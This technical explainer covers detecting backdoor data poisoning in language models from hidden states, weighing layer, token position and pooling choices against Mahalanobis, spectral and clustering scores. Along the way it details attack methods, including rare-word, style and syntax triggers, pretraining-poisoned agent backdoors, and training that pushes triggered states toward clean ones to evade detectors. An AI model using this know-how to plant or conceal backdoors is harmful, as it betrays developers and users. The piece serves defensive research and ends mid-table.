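# Choosing layers, token positions and pooling for detecting poisoned text from a language model's hidden states

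## What does a poison detector read inside a language model?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. In a backdoor attack, that behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

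Many detectors use a model's hidden states to look for poisoned texts. Hidden states are the vectors that the model computes for each token (a word or a piece of one) while producing an output. Even a short text produces more than a thousand of these vectors. Most detectors keep only one, and published detectors use quite different methods to choose it.

### Poisoned examples and their triggers

IMDB is a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. An attacker can poison it by inserting the meaningless token "mn" into some negative reviews and changing their labels to positive. A classifier trained on the result learns to judge reviews, but also learns that "mn" means positive. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran such rare-word attacks on BERT, a model that developers often adapt for text classification, by poisoning 10% of the training data.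 The backdoored classifier got 93.2% of clean test reviews right, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained without the poison, and attacks using the trigger word succeeded about 96% of the time.

*Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general poisoning method. The attacker takes a subset S of the training set D, typically 1–10% of the examples, adds the trigger to each text and sets every label to one target class. The victim then trains on (D − S) ∪ S′, where S′ is the altered subset.

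The odd choice of word has a reason. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", and later studies took these over. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on innocent texts and give the attack away, and later training on clean data would probably overwrite the association. Rare words avoid both problems. In one of their examples, a single "cf" in a sentence about a "lifeless" film moved the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. (Their attacker hands out a pretrained model with altered weights instead of a poisoned dataset, but the trigger works the same way.)

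A poisoning trigger can be a fixed sentence instead of a rare word. For short reviews, Chen, Yang and colleagues used "I have watched it with my friends three weeks ago." The sentence looks ordinary by itself, but it recurs word for word in every poisoned text.

Triggers based on writing style or sentence structure contain no fixed string to search for. With the style trigger, which Qi and colleagues (2021) studied in *Mind the Style of Text!*, the attacker uses a model to rewrite each text in a chosen style, such as that of the Bible. The structure trigger comes from *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), in which a paraphrasing model rewrites each text to fit a rare grammatical template. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual template as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop, as in "When the lights came up,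 the audience had left." The paraphrase roughly preserves the meaning, and the trigger is a property of the whole sentence.

These four kinds remain the standard test set, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses three of them. They may not cover what a real attacker would do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used as triggers file paths that contain a company's name, which appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then trained the model into a command-line agent on clean data only. Their largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the triggered prompts, compared with 10.5% for a conventional rare-string trigger.

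Training data for a model that generates text often has no class label to flip, and a poisoned example consists of a prompt and a response. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful questions without a trigger, followed by refusals, and on harmful questions with a trigger, followed by harmful answers. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) poisoned question-answering data so that the model would answer triggered questions with an invitation to click a malicious link. The evidence of poisoning may therefore lie in the prompt, the response or how the two fit together, and a detector that reads only the prompt or only the response can miss it.

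### From tokens to an array of vectors

BERT and Llama are both transformers and build their hidden states in much the same way. A tokenizer splits the text into T tokens, and a lookup table gives each token a starting vector, which is 768 numbers long in BERT-base. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which replaces every token's vector with an updated one of the same length. After layer ℓ, the model has T hidden states, one per token. Papers also call these hidden states activations, features, embeddings or representations.

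Tokens exchange information inside a layer through attention. From each token's current vector the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, which are three shorter vectors of length m. The weight that token t gives to token s is

wₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √m) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ / √m)

and token t receives the weighted sum Σₛ wₜₛvₛ. The layer does this several times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and adds the combined result to the token's vector. A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. The token "mn" starts out as one odd vector among many. If other tokens give it weight, traces of it pass into their states too, and the next layer can spread them further.

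Encoders and decoders differ in which tokens the sums run over. BERT, an encoder, is trained to fill in blanks in a text. The words on both sides of a blank are useful, so s and r run over all T tokens and every token can draw on every other. Llama, a decoder, is trained to predict the next token. If a token could draw on what follows it, the answer would already be in the input, so the model applies a causal mask that lets token t draw only on tokens 1 to t.

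Suppose the trigger "mn" is token 40 of a 128-token review. In a decoder, the states of tokens 1 to 39 are the same at every layer as they would be without the trigger, so no scoring method can find poison in them. Only the final token can draw on the entire text. In an encoder, any position might carry a trace of the trigger. The encoder BERT places a special token, [CLS], in front of every text. This token has no meaning of its own, but it can draw on all the others, and classifiers commonly use its final state to represent the whole text. A decoder's first token could not be used this way because it has no earlier tokens to draw on.

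### One vector out of 1,536

BERT-base has 12 layers, so it produces 12 × 128 = 1,536 hidden states for a text of 128 tokens. Each state has 768 numbers, for a total of 1,179,648. Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, produces about 16.8 million numbers for a text of the same length. Most detectors reduce these numbers to a single vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT's case, before scoring the text.

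One reason is that many detectors measure how far a vector lies from clean data, which requires estimating how its entries vary together. A vector of 768 entries has 295,296 variances and covariances, already a lot to estimate from the thousand or so clean texts a defender might have. The full array has about 700 billion. Texts also differ in length and wording, so token 40 of one review has no natural counterpart in the next.

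Writing h(ℓ, t) for the state of token t after layer ℓ, the commonest reductions have the form

v = (1/|P|) Σ h(ℓ, t), summed over the tokens t in P

where P is a set of token positions. If P holds only the first position, v is BERT's [CLS] state. With only position T in it, v is the last-token state, the natural candidate in a decoder. With all the positions in it, v is the mean over the text. Pooling means any rule that merges many states into one vector. The mean is the usual choice, though a rule can also take the largest value in each dimension.

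A poor choice for any part of the formula can hide the poison. If a trigger changes the state of only one token out of 128, averaging shrinks the change to 1/128 of its size. A style trigger affects most tokens, so averaging should weaken its effect less. The layer matters at least as much. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers across 14 combinations of attack and model, and the best one to monitor ranged from layer 3 to layer 45. A detector can also use several layers. Chen, Yang and colleagues read the [CLS] state after each of BERT's 12 layers, reduce each state to a distance and combine the twelve distances.

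### Whose hidden states?

The same text produces different hidden states in different models, so the choice of model comes before the choice of layer, token position and pooling. A detector can use hidden states from a model trained on the suspect data, or from an unmodified pretrained model that was never trained on the poison.

A model trained on poisoned data learns to assign texts with the trigger to the target class regardless of what else they contain, so their hidden states must differ from those of clean texts somewhere in its layers. CUBE, an earlier filter, relies on this difference. It trains a model on the suspect dataset, groups the texts by their hidden states and keeps the largest group as clean. This requires training once on data that may be poisoned and again on the texts that the filter keeps.

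A model without a backdoor has no learned response to "mn", but its hidden states can still reflect the token's presence. Tang and colleagues froze RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained a small classifier on its hidden states, using movie-review sentences of which 5% were poisoned. The classifier quickly fitted the poisoned examples when it used states from the lower layers, both for the trigger word "bb" and for Bible style, while it did much worse on the clean ones. RoBERTa had no backdoor, but the classifier learned from the attacker's labels, so the experiment does not show that the triggers would stand out without those labels.

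*PKAD* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses those labels directly. Its filter reads hidden states from Gemma-7b, a pretrained Google model, before any training on the suspect data. A negative review falsely labelled positive still has a hidden state close to those of other negative reviews. The filter takes the texts whose labels least match their hidden states as a first guess at the poison, then uses what those texts have in common to find more.

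The PKAD paper compared its filter with CUBE on datasets in which 2% of the texts were poisoned. It used F1, a score that falls both when a filter misses poison and when it flags clean texts. For inserted words, PKAD scored 98.2% against CUBE's 55.0% on AG News (news articles) and 98.4% against 1.7% on TREC (questions). On SST-2 (review sentences), CUBE scored slightly higher, 98.0% to 97.2%. These results don't establish that untouched models are better to read, because the two methods also differ in how they use hidden states to decide whether a text is poisoned. PKAD's first step also relies on a mismatch that exists only because the attacker changed the labels. In a clean-label attack, where the poisoned texts keep labels that suit them, that step has little mismatch to detect, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

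A detector can also compare the hidden states of two models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a public reference model to reproduce a suspect model's hidden states on harmless text, then scores each new prompt by how much the two models differ on it. A large difference can reveal hidden behaviour, because the reference model was not trained on text that triggers it.

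### Filtering a training set and screening inputs

Where the poison enters determines which of these models a defender can read. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model). A poisoned dataset calls for filtering the training set, while a poisoned checkpoint calls for screening the inputs to a finished model. Both tasks are called poison detection, but results on one are weaker evidence about the other than the shared name suggests.

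A defender filtering a training set has the whole dataset, with its labels or responses, and can study all the poisoned texts together. A few hundred texts that share a trigger may form a visible group even if none looks odd alone. But the defender has no text known to be clean, and the labels are suspect. The defender can read hidden states from a model that was not trained on the dataset, or train a model on it and read those.

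A filter that removes a large share of the poison can still leave enough behind for an attack, because an attack needs so little. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Removing too much clean text can also make the model less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues used a version of CUBE on the WebQA question-answering data, it caught every poisoned example but flagged many clean ones, and in the Bible-style test the final model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 37.8%.

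Some poisoned text contains few signs that a filter can detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, written to look like ordinary training pairs, with 5,040 benign ones. It applied several filters to different parts of each pair, and most combinations of filter and part found no poison.

Someone screening inputs has a finished model and checks new texts one at a time. Each text comes without a label, so a mismatch test like PKAD's can't be used. In the setting of Chen, Yang and colleagues, the user got the model from an untrusted third party and cannot obtain its training data, but has a small clean validation set, about 1,000 texts for SST-2 and 2,000 for IMDB. From those texts, the user can learn what normal hidden states look like in this model and set a threshold that wrongly rejects, say, 5% of clean inputs. The natural model to read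 is the suspect one itself. The backdoor may have come from poisoned data or from direct edits to the weights, and the screen has to work in both cases.

Chen, Yang and colleagues call a clean validation set a weak requirement that is easy to meet, while Chen, Cao and colleagues object that clean samples may be hard to get in practice. Both could be right about their own setting. A company that runs a review classifier can have staff read and label a thousand reviews. It is much harder to certify that a thousand examples from a scraped or crowdsourced training set are clean when the poison may look like everything else in it.

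For generative models, the tokens a detector can read also depend on whether it filters training data or screens prompts sent to a finished model. Training data includes responses, so a filter can read the hidden states of the response tokens, where the attacker's intended output appears. A new prompt has no response yet, so a screen can read the state at the last prompt token and decide before the model answers. It can also let the model start writing and read those states too, but by then an agent may already have issued a command.

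## How does a detector score a hidden state as suspicious?

Once a detector has reduced a text to one vector v, it needs a rule that turns v into a number and a threshold above which it flags the text. A defender with some clean texts can measure how far v lies from their vectors. A defender without clean texts can look for a group of unusual vectors among those that share a label.

### Distance from clean data

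The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Chen, Yang and colleagues use in their detector, DAN. The defender runs the clean texts through the model and averages the vectors of each class j to get a centre cⱼ. The deviations from these centres give a covariance matrix

S = (1/N) Σ (v − c)(v − c)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the N clean texts and c is the centre of each text's own class. S records how much clean vectors vary in each direction. The score of a new text is

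M(v) = minⱼ (v − cⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − cⱼ)

which is the squared distance to the nearest class centre. (Some papers take the square root. At a single layer this leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.)

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, which vary independently in clean texts with variances of 4 and 0.01. If a trigger moves a text 1 unit from its class centre along the first axis, the text's squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/4 = 0.25, which is unremarkable because clean texts average 2. The same shift along the second axis gives 1²/0.01 = 100. In BERT's 768 dimensions, clean texts average about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39 if the vectors are Gaussian. A shift that adds 100 to the squared distance would still be noticeable, but one that adds 20 would not.

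The score depends on the size of the trigger's shift relative to clean variation in the same direction, and this ratio changes with the layer and the pooling. Averaging over 128 tokens cuts a one-token shift to 1/128 of its size, but it also reduces variation among clean texts. If tokens varied independently, the clean variance would fall to 1/128 too, and the squared distance would shrink by a factor of 128 instead of 128². Tokens in a real text share a topic and a tone, so the clean variance falls by less and the squared distance shrinks by more than a factor of 128. Similarly, a later layer may enlarge the shift but enlarge clean variation even more.

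S⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions in which clean texts vary least, and small samples estimate those directions badly. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, S has no inverse. The texts used for fitting also end up closer to the centres than new clean texts do. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore fit the centres and S on 80% of their clean texts and use the other 20% to estimate the mean and spread of the distances for clean texts.

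*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) stabilizes the estimate by shrinkage, which usually means mixing S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. In the two-entry example, mixing 90% S with 10% of that matrix raises the smaller variance from 0.01 to about 0.21, which lowers the score from 100 to 4.8. Shrinkage helps prevent false alarms from badly estimated directions, but it can also make a trigger harder to detect, because the trigger may show up in those same directions.

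The Mahalanobis distance also works best if every class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this in image models, where the task was to spot images unlike the training data. In models where the distance worked poorly, vector lengths varied far more than a Gaussian allows. Long vectors scored as suspicious and short ones as normal, regardless of which images were actually unusual. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting improved detection consistently across 44 models.

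### The direction of greatest spread

The spectral signature score needs no clean texts. It comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, and works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and collect the vectors v₁, …, vₙ of all examples with one label.
2. Subtract their mean v̄ from each vector.
3. Find the top singular direction u, the unit vector along which the centred vectors spread out most.
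4. Score each example by its squared projection, τᵢ = ((vᵢ − v̄)·u)².
5. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the most poison the defender expects. Do the same for every other label, then retrain.

To see why this can work, let ε be the poisoned share of the label's examples and Δ the difference between the mean of the poisoned vectors and the mean of the clean ones. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between their means. If this variance is large enough, u points roughly along that line. Because most examples are clean, the overall mean lies near the clean group's mean. At 5% poisoning, the poisoned group's mean is 0.95‖Δ‖ from the overall mean, while the clean group's mean is only 0.05‖Δ‖ from it. Squaring these distances turns the 19-fold difference into a 361-fold one.

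Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is a ceiling on the variance of either group in any direction. Separable here means that some threshold on the distance along u has less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it. At 5% poisoning the squared gap must be 120σ², which makes the gap about 11σ. At 1% it must be 600σ², or about 24.5σ. A version of the theorem for finite datasets has 10 in place of 6, which raises the gaps to about 14σ and 32σ.

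These gaps are sufficient but not necessary, because the proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. The guarantee also allows nearly half of the examples above the threshold to be clean. The dependence on ε is still a problem for a defender, because attacks can work well at low poisoning rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, found that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

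Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 poisoned images to one label, and one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them. The 57 remained in a run where the backdoor worked on only 74.2% of triggered test images. In most runs where it worked more than 95% of the time, at most one poisoned image remained. The method doesn't identify which label is poisoned, so with this setting it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, 3,750 in all, to catch the 250 poisoned ones.

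Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the spectral score does not rescale directions by their clean variance. Take the two-entry vectors again, and let 5% of one label's texts carry a trigger that shifts them by 1 along the second axis. The variance on that axis rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, still far below the 4 on the first axis. The top direction u therefore stays on the first axis, where poisoned and clean texts look the same, and the score misses a shift that the Mahalanobis distance rates at 100. The shift would have to exceed 9.2 before u turned towards it. A layer or pooling rule that suits one score can therefore be useless for the other. (DUP also has a score called a spectral signature, but it measures how a single text's vector changes from layer to layer.)

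### Splitting a label into two groups

Clustering looks for the poisoned group directly. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a model on the suspect data and collect the last hidden layer's vectors for each label. They compress each vector to ten numbers because distances between points become less informative in very high dimensions. The 2-means algorithm then places two centres and repeatedly assigns each compressed vector z to the nearer centre m and moves each centre to the mean of its group. Each round lowers the total squared distance Σ‖z − m‖² until the groups stop changing.

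In their text experiment, they added the string "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews, labelled those reviews negative and trained a small convolutional classifier on the result. The vectors labelled negative split into groups of 4,798 and 479. The most common words in the smaller group included the trigger, along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews to share. When 10% of the reviews labelled negative were poisoned, the split separated poisoned from clean reviews perfectly.

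But 2-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender must still decide whether the smaller one is suspicious. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Relative size.** A clean label should split more or less evenly, while a poisoned one should split into a large and a small group. Their clean film reviews split 56% to 44%, but two clean labels in an image dataset split 70% to 30%.
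- **Silhouette score.** This compares each vector's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and is high when there is a real gap. It was 0.30 for the poisoned reviews and 0.07 for clean ones. For one class of traffic signs, however, it was 0.09 with poison and 0.09 without.
- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains the model without the suspect group and checks which label the new model gives those examples. It classified 95% of the smaller group of reviews as positive, their original label. This was the most reliable test, and the most expensive.

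Rare poison is also harder to detect by clustering. Separating the poisoned group lowers the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², the same quantity as in the spectral argument. Cutting a Gaussian clean group in half along its widest direction lowers it by about 0.64σ², where σ² is now the variance in that direction. The algorithm tends towards whichever split lowers the distance more, so the gap ‖Δ‖ must exceed roughly 3.7σ at 5% poisoning, and roughly 8σ at 1%, for it to favour separating the poisoned group. If the gap is smaller, the two clusters are likely to reflect an ordinary difference, such as review length.

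### Measuring the errors

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's scores separate poisoned texts from clean ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random poisoned text scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A detector in use does need a threshold, and its errors are measured by two rates. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean texts it wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of poisoned texts it lets through. Chen, Yang and colleagues count only texts that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, and set the threshold so that the FRR is 5% on clean validation texts.

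A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every poisoned text when its threshold is set for a low FRR. Suppose there are 100 clean texts and 10 poisoned ones. Ten of the clean texts are unusual and score higher than all the poisoned ones, and the other 90 score lower than all the poisoned ones. Each poisoned text outranks 90 of the 100 clean ones, so the AUROC is 90%. But a threshold with an FRR of 5% flags the five highest-scoring clean texts and none of the poisoned ones, so the FAR is 100%.

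A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most poisoned texts at a low FRR. Hu, Ding and colleagues tested NAS, an earlier detector that counts neurons whose values fall outside their normal range, on a backdoored BART model with a rare-word trigger. Its AUROC was 94.64%, but at an FRR of 4.61% it let through 80.92% of the poisoned texts (the FAR). On BERT, its AUROC was 99.14% and its FAR was 0.32%. In general, the FAR can be no higher than (1 − AUROC)/FRR. At a 5% FRR, an AUROC of 99% therefore limits the FAR to 20%, but an AUROC of 95% or less does not limit it at all.

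When poison is rare, even a filter with low error rates can discard many more clean texts than poisoned ones. If 250 of 100,000 training texts are poisoned, a filter with a 5% false rejection rate (FRR) and a 0% false acceptance rate (FAR) removes all 250, along with almost 5,000 clean texts.

Papers also name the two errors inconsistently. The appendix of the DUP paper defines FAR as the share of clean samples flagged and FRR as the share of poisoned samples missed, the reverse of the DAN paper's definitions. The appendix probably swapped them by mistake. The DUP paper sets its threshold for a 5% FRR using only clean texts, which is possible only if FRR refers to clean texts, and most FRRs in its main results are close to 5%. A reader who trusted the appendix would conclude that NAS on BART missed under 5% of the poisoned texts and flagged four-fifths of the clean ones.

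"False positive" also means different things in different papers. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that write by filling in masked tokens, it means a clean input that the detector flags. The paper's method detects 99.3% of poisoned inputs at a 5% false positive rate, which is a FAR of 0.7% at an FRR of 5%. Müller and Hein treat normal images as the positives, so their false positive is an abnormal image that the detector accepts.

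| Source | Normal input flagged | Poisoned or abnormal input let through |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yang and colleagues (DAN) | FRR | FAR |
| Hu, Ding and colleagues (DUP), appendix | FAR | FRR |
| *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | false positive rate | 1 − detection rate |
| Müller and Hein | 1 − true positive rate | false positive rate |

### When a poisoned text looks clean

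The distance to the nearest class centre can miss a trigger that moves a text well into the target class, because the formula takes the minimum over all classes. In a one-dimensional example, clean negative reviews are centred on −10 and clean positive ones on +10, with a variance of 1 in each class. A trigger that moves a negative review from −10 to 0 gives it a squared distance of 100 from both centres. A trigger with twice the effect moves the review to +10, the centre of the target class, where its squared distance to the nearest centre is 0 and it scores as less suspicious than most clean reviews.

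A successful backdoor moves poisoned texts toward the target class, because the classifier assigns labels from the final hidden state. When Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the weight-editing attack of Kurita and colleagues on BERT, distance-based detection had an AUROC of 51.79% at the last layer, close to chance, but over 99% at layer 6. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) shows the movement more directly in image models. Poisoned images stayed farther from the target class than its clean images did until a particular layer, where the trigger took effect and moved them closer. With one standard attack, poisoned images and clean target-class images had similar vectors by the last layer of the feature extractor.

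DUP replaces the class centres with a single centre for all clean data, which still leaves a blind spot, but in a different place. In the one-entry example, that centre would be at 0, so the half-moved review would look the most normal, and the fully moved one would look like any other positive review.

Spectral and clustering scores also fail if the poisoned texts merge with the target class, because no gap Δ remains. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues expected a gap to survive even in the last hidden layer, because poisoned examples keep features of their original class and so the model reaches the same label for different reasons. In their image experiments, the poisoned vectors did lie near their original class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that examples with subtle triggers may not separate well, such as CIFAR-10 images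 with a single altered pixel. Yet Tran and colleagues removed most of the poisoned images with single-pixel triggers from the same dataset, so the trigger alone doesn't determine whether poisoned examples separate.

An attacker who controls training can also deliberately bring the hidden states of triggered prompts closer to those of clean ones. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to give a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. The Mahalanobis distance detected triggered prompts with an AUROC of 94.3%. When the training also penalised triggered prompts for lying far from clean ones, the AUROC fell to 66.0%, while the backdoor still worked every time. Dividing the vectors by their lengths raised the AUROC to 85.3%, perhaps because the penalty had targeted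 only the distance computed without this step.

A backdoor in Gemma was hard to detect even without such a penalty. In another test by Keenan and colleagues, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, with no fixed word or tag. The backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.4%, where 50% is chance.

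## In encoder models, should it read [CLS] or average the tokens?

In an encoder such as BERT, a detector usually scores either the [CLS] state or the mean of all the token states. The [CLS] state is the better default for screening inputs to a finished classifier, because a backdoor can't change the predicted label without changing that state. The argument for [CLS] is weaker when a defender filters training data with a model that never learned the trigger. The mean has an advantage when a trigger, such as a writing style, affects every token a little.

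### What each vector contains

Averaging gives each of a text's T tokens a weight of 1/T, so the trigger "mn" in a 200-token review gets a weight of 0.005. The [CLS] state also draws on weighted averages, but attention sets the weights. If attention gives the trigger a weight of 0.3, [CLS] takes in 60 times as much of it as an even average would, but if attention spreads evenly over the review, [CLS] dilutes the trigger as much as the mean does.

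To fine-tune BERT as a classifier, developers add a small output layer that receives only the final [CLS] state. Training adjusts the model so that this state encodes whatever predicts the label, and in poisoned data the trigger predicts the label almost perfectly. The final states of the other tokens have no effect on the output, so training shapes them only indirectly.

Because of this focus on the label, information that doesn't help the classifier can fade from [CLS]. By the last layer, a poisoned text's [CLS] state may also look like that of any other text in the target class. This happened with the weight-editing attack that left last-layer detection near chance.

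Without fine-tuning, there is less reason to expect [CLS] to summarize the text. BERT's pretraining uses [CLS] for only one task, predicting whether one passage followed another in the source document. RoBERTa's pretraining omits that task, so nothing in it specifically trains the first token to represent the whole text.

### How averaging dilutes a trigger

Consider the token states along the direction in which a trigger shifts them. Clean states vary along it for two reasons. Texts differ from one another in topic and tone, with standard deviation σ_doc, and tokens within a text differ, with standard deviation σ_tok. Averaging T tokens leaves the variation between texts as it was. If the differences between tokens are independent, averaging divides their variance by T. Across clean texts, the mean therefore has a standard deviation of

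√(σ_doc² + σ_tok²/T)

A trigger that shifts m of the T states by δ shifts their mean by (m/T)δ. Dividing the size of this shift by the clean standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

R = (m|δ|/T) / √(σ_doc² + σ_tok²/T)

R can fall quickly as texts get longer. Suppose a trigger word shifts only its own state, by |δ| = 10, with σ_doc = 0.5 and σ_tok = 3. In a 20-token text, the mean shifts by 0.5 against a standard deviation of 0.84, so R is 0.60. In a 200-token text, it shifts by 0.05 against a standard deviation of 0.54, so R is 0.09. If both groups of texts are Gaussian and the detector knows the direction of the shift, the AUROC is Φ(R/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 66% for the short texts and 53% for the long ones.

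These lengths are realistic. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports average lengths of 19 words for the review sentences in SST-2 and 232 words for the full reviews in IMDB.

Now suppose a style trigger shifts every state by 0.5. The mean shifts by 0.5 at any length, while the noise shrinks as the text grows, so R rises from 0.60 at 20 tokens to 0.92 at 200, and the AUROC from 66% to 74%. R can't exceed |δ|/σ_doc, which is 1 here, however long the text, because averaging within a text doesn't remove the differences between texts.

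Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens, so one odd token can determine the result. Suppose the word trigger's whole shift of 10 falls in a single dimension. With the same invented numbers, the largest of 20 clean values in that dimension averages about 5.6 above the centre, and the largest of 200 about 8.2. A token shifted by 10 will often exceed both. For max pooling, R in the table is the average rise in the maximum, divided by the maximum's standard deviation in clean texts.

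| Invented trigger | Mean, 20 tokens | Mean, 200 tokens | Max, 20 tokens | Max, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token shifts by 10 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Every token shifts by 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Max pooling does worse than the mean on the style trigger because the largest of many values varies more than their average. Its performance also depends on how the shift is distributed over the dimensions. A shift of −10 would leave the maximum almost unchanged, and a shift of 10 spread evenly over 768 dimensions would change each by only 0.36.

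The calculations for the word trigger assume that the trigger changes only its own state, which is true only before the first attention layer. If every token then attends to the trigger with weight w, every state receives w times the trigger's value vector, and so does the mean, whatever the length of the text. But with even attention w is 1/T, so the signal in the mean is diluted just as before. It avoids this dilution only if many tokens attend to the trigger with a weight far above 1/T.

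Averaging also makes texts of different lengths hard to compare. With the invented numbers, the clean variance of the mean is 0.70 at 20 tokens and 0.295 at 200. Suppose all 768 of BERT's dimensions behave this way and a defender fits one covariance matrix to an equal mix of both lengths. Short clean texts would have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,080 and long ones about 455, so the detector would mostly be measuring length. A defender who averages should compare texts with clean ones of similar length.

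The average should also leave out padding, the filler tokens added to make all texts in a batch the same length. If a 20-token text is padded to 128 tokens and the average includes the padding, the trigger's shift shrinks to 1/128 of its size instead of 1/20.

### Evidence from text classifiers

DAN, the detector of Chen, Yang and colleagues, uses only [CLS] states, so its results indirectly show how well [CLS] works on longer texts. With thresholds set for a 5% FRR, DAN missed none of the SST-2 sentences poisoned with a rare word and only 0.03% of the much longer poisoned IMDB reviews. Rare-word backdoors that the attacker planted by editing weights were harder to detect in the long reviews. The FAR rose from 2.80% on SST-2 to 11.22% on IMDB for the attack of Kurita and colleagues, and from 0% to 2.27% for an attack that alters only the trigger word's input embedding. The two datasets differ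 in more than length, and DAN combines all 12 layers, but [CLS] states can clearly reveal a one-word trigger in a text of more than 200 words.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on [CLS] itself. The attacker trains a general-purpose model to produce a preset [CLS] vector whenever a trigger appears, so the backdoor may carry over to any classifier a user builds on the model. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a model with this backdoor on four datasets and measured how often the attack worked with one trigger per text and with three.

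| Dataset | Average length in words | Success with one trigger | Success with three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (offensive posts) | 14 | 11.2% | 68.5% |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 19 | 69.0% | 90.7% |
| AG News (news articles) | 38 | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Lingspam (emails) | 695 | 0.2% | 17.5% |

Cui and colleagues attribute the failures on AG News and Lingspam to large training sets and long texts. Lingspam has the smallest training set of the four, with 2,604 examples, so length is the more likely cause there. The gain from adding triggers also fits the dilution formula, in which the shift grows with m. But length can't explain all the poor results, because a single trigger did poorly on the very short HSOL posts too.

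For a defender screening inputs to a classifier, this kind of dilution is mostly harmless, because if too little of the trigger reaches the final [CLS] state to change the label, the attack has failed too. But it can harm a defender filtering a training set, because a poisoned text that barely changes [CLS] in the filtering model can still teach a backdoor to the model that trains on it.

CUBE, the clustering filter that Cui and colleagues propose, trains RoBERTa on the suspect data and clusters what the paper calls the last hidden state. The code of OpenBackdoor, the toolkit released with the paper, suggests that this means the first token, RoBERTa's equivalent of [CLS]. A function that collects hidden states for plotting takes that token's last-layer state h and computes

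z = tanh(Wh + b)

where W and b are weights from the classifier's own output layers. CUBE presumably clusters the same vectors. It compresses each one to ten numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It then looks for dense groups with an algorithm called HDBSCAN, which doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.

Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, filtered it with CUBE and trained BERT on what remained. The table gives the share of triggered texts on which the attack still worked, with the result of a perfect filter in brackets.

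| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 15.9% (12.3%) | 100% (7.8%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
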